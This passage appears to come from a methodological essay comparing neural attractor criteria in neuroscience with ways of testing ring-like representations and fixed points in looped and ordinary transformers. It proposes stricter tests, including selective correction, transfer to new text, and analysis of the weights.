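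An attractor may still have little to do with how a model finds its answer. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that it's trivial to build a system that always converges, but the fixed point must also depend on the input to be useful. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a trained model that reaches the answer on the way to its fixed point and loses it by the time it arrives. Once the state has stopped changing, every further loop is identical, so measurements of those loops contain no information about the steps that came before. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) reports on 64 looped transformers that all had perfect accuracy on familiar problem lengths. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and measurements taken in the final loops could not be used to predict which models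 would succeed.

Convergence is also weaker evidence when designers build it in. The models in *Solve the Loop* (2026) repeat an update until the state almost stops changing, so we should expect to find an equilibrium. *T²MLR* (2026) is a more promising place to look for memory. It passes an activation from the middle layers at one token to the middle layers at the next, which gives generation a state of constant size that an experimenter could perturb and then follow from token to token.

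### What researchers can do in models but not in brains

Language models are in some respects much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every activation at every layer and token, rather than just a sample of cells, and the same input gives the same activations apart from rounding differences. An activation that appears to be off the manifold really is off it, whereas an apparent departure from the ring in mice may be noise in the spike counts.

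Researchers can also run a language model on exactly the same text with and without one change, so the difference between the runs is the effect of that change. *VERS* used such a replay to separate the influence of the cache from that of the text. An experimenter who stimulates a fly has to compare that trial with others in which the fly was moving differently or its neurons were in another state. No comparable experiment could give a living animal identical input after two different perturbations.

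The weights are fully known, whereas the fly's wiring diagram leaves the strengths of its connections uncertain. In a looped model, researchers can calculate how a small push δ changes during one loop:

δᵢ₊₁ = Jδᵢ

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. If every eigenvalue of J is smaller than 1 in size, all sufficiently small pushes eventually die away. In a continuous ring, one eigenvalue would equal 1 at every point, with its eigenvector pointing along the ring. In brains, researchers have to infer this from slow, noisy drift. Pushes can still grow for a few loops before they shrink, so a short simulation could give the wrong answer where the eigenvalues would not.

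Knowing a model's weights even makes it possible to prove things about its dynamics. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studied how, as the input changes, an attractor for a wrong answer can meet an unstable fixed point, so that both disappear. It used computer-assisted verification to establish the exact point at which this happens in a trained model. Neuroscientists can't do this for any living circuit because they don't know its equations.

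Researchers can run an almost unlimited number of interventions on a transformer. They can start a model from thousands of states, and they can retrain it with one property changed, as Blayney and colleagues did with ρ. But someone who tries enough layers, tokens and subspaces will probably find a combination in which an intervention appears to work. Researchers should therefore choose the combination on one set of prompts and test it on another. They also still need varied data, because even complete recordings cover only the prompts they chose.

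### Which criteria to change

The differences affect each of Khona and Fiete's criteria, as well as the supporting evidence from anatomy, in a different way.

| Evidence used for brains | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Make stricter | Make stricter |
| Return | Replace with a test of selective correction | Keep, and follow for many loops |
| Invariance, including sleep | Replace with transfer to new text | Keep, using a neutral input |
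| Isometry | Drop, unless the proposed computation needs it | Keep for integrators |
| Symmetrical wiring | Replace with an analysis of the weights | Replace with an analysis of the weights |

Khona and Fiete conclude that the mouse brain has a whole circuit dedicated only to head direction. A residual stream holds many features in superposition, so its activations as a whole never lie on a weekday circle. Researchers have to choose a subspace first, and they usually choose one in which the circle is easy to see. A low-dimensional shape in that subspace is therefore less surprising than one in a whole circuit. Researchers could run a stricter test by choosing the subspace using some prompts, looking for the shape in others, and reporting how much of the total variance it accounts for.

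A circuit dedicated to direction can correct any movement off the ring. A transformer can't do this, because movement off the weekday circle might represent the month, the speaker or the tone of the text, and removing it would destroy those features. A test for correction should therefore compare two edits of equal size. The first gives the weekday an unnatural value, such as a point near the centre of the circle, and the second changes another feature to a natural value. If correction is selective, later layers would shrink the first edit and preserve the second. Activation plateaus are not enough to establish this, because they show that the output is insensitive to a small change but not where the activation went.

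**Invariance.** A transformer has no natural counterpart to sleep, since it computes nothing without tokens. A prompt that doesn't mention a day is a poor substitute, because an ordinary transformer has no day stored from before the prompt. Researchers can instead fit a manifold to one kind of text and test it, without refitting, on other subjects, languages and tasks. If the manifold still fits, that would show that the model represents the concept consistently. It should not count as evidence for an attractor, because a purely feedforward network could pass the same test.

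Researchers should not expect the same shape throughout the network. Anyone who claims that the weekday representations at the day's name and at the answer belong to one manifold should show how the layers in between transform the first into the second.

A transformer that calculates each value afresh does not need the equal spacing (isometry) of an integrator, and it may reasonably represent common values more finely than rare ones. Equal spacing does matter if the proposed mechanism applies the same rotation everywhere, as when Haiku compares character count with line width. Uneven spacing should then produce predictable errors that researchers can look for.

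Khona and Fiete point out that the symmetry behind a brain's attractor may be hard to see because the relevant connections can span more than one network. Researchers who study a language model have all the weights, so they should identify which weights implement any mechanism they claim to have found. Attention patterns alone are not enough, because they show where information comes from but not what later layers do with it. If researchers claim that a model holds a value on a ring, the weights should contain a route by which the value at one step influences the value at the next. An ordinary transformer has no such route within a single pass at one token, even if its activations look circular.
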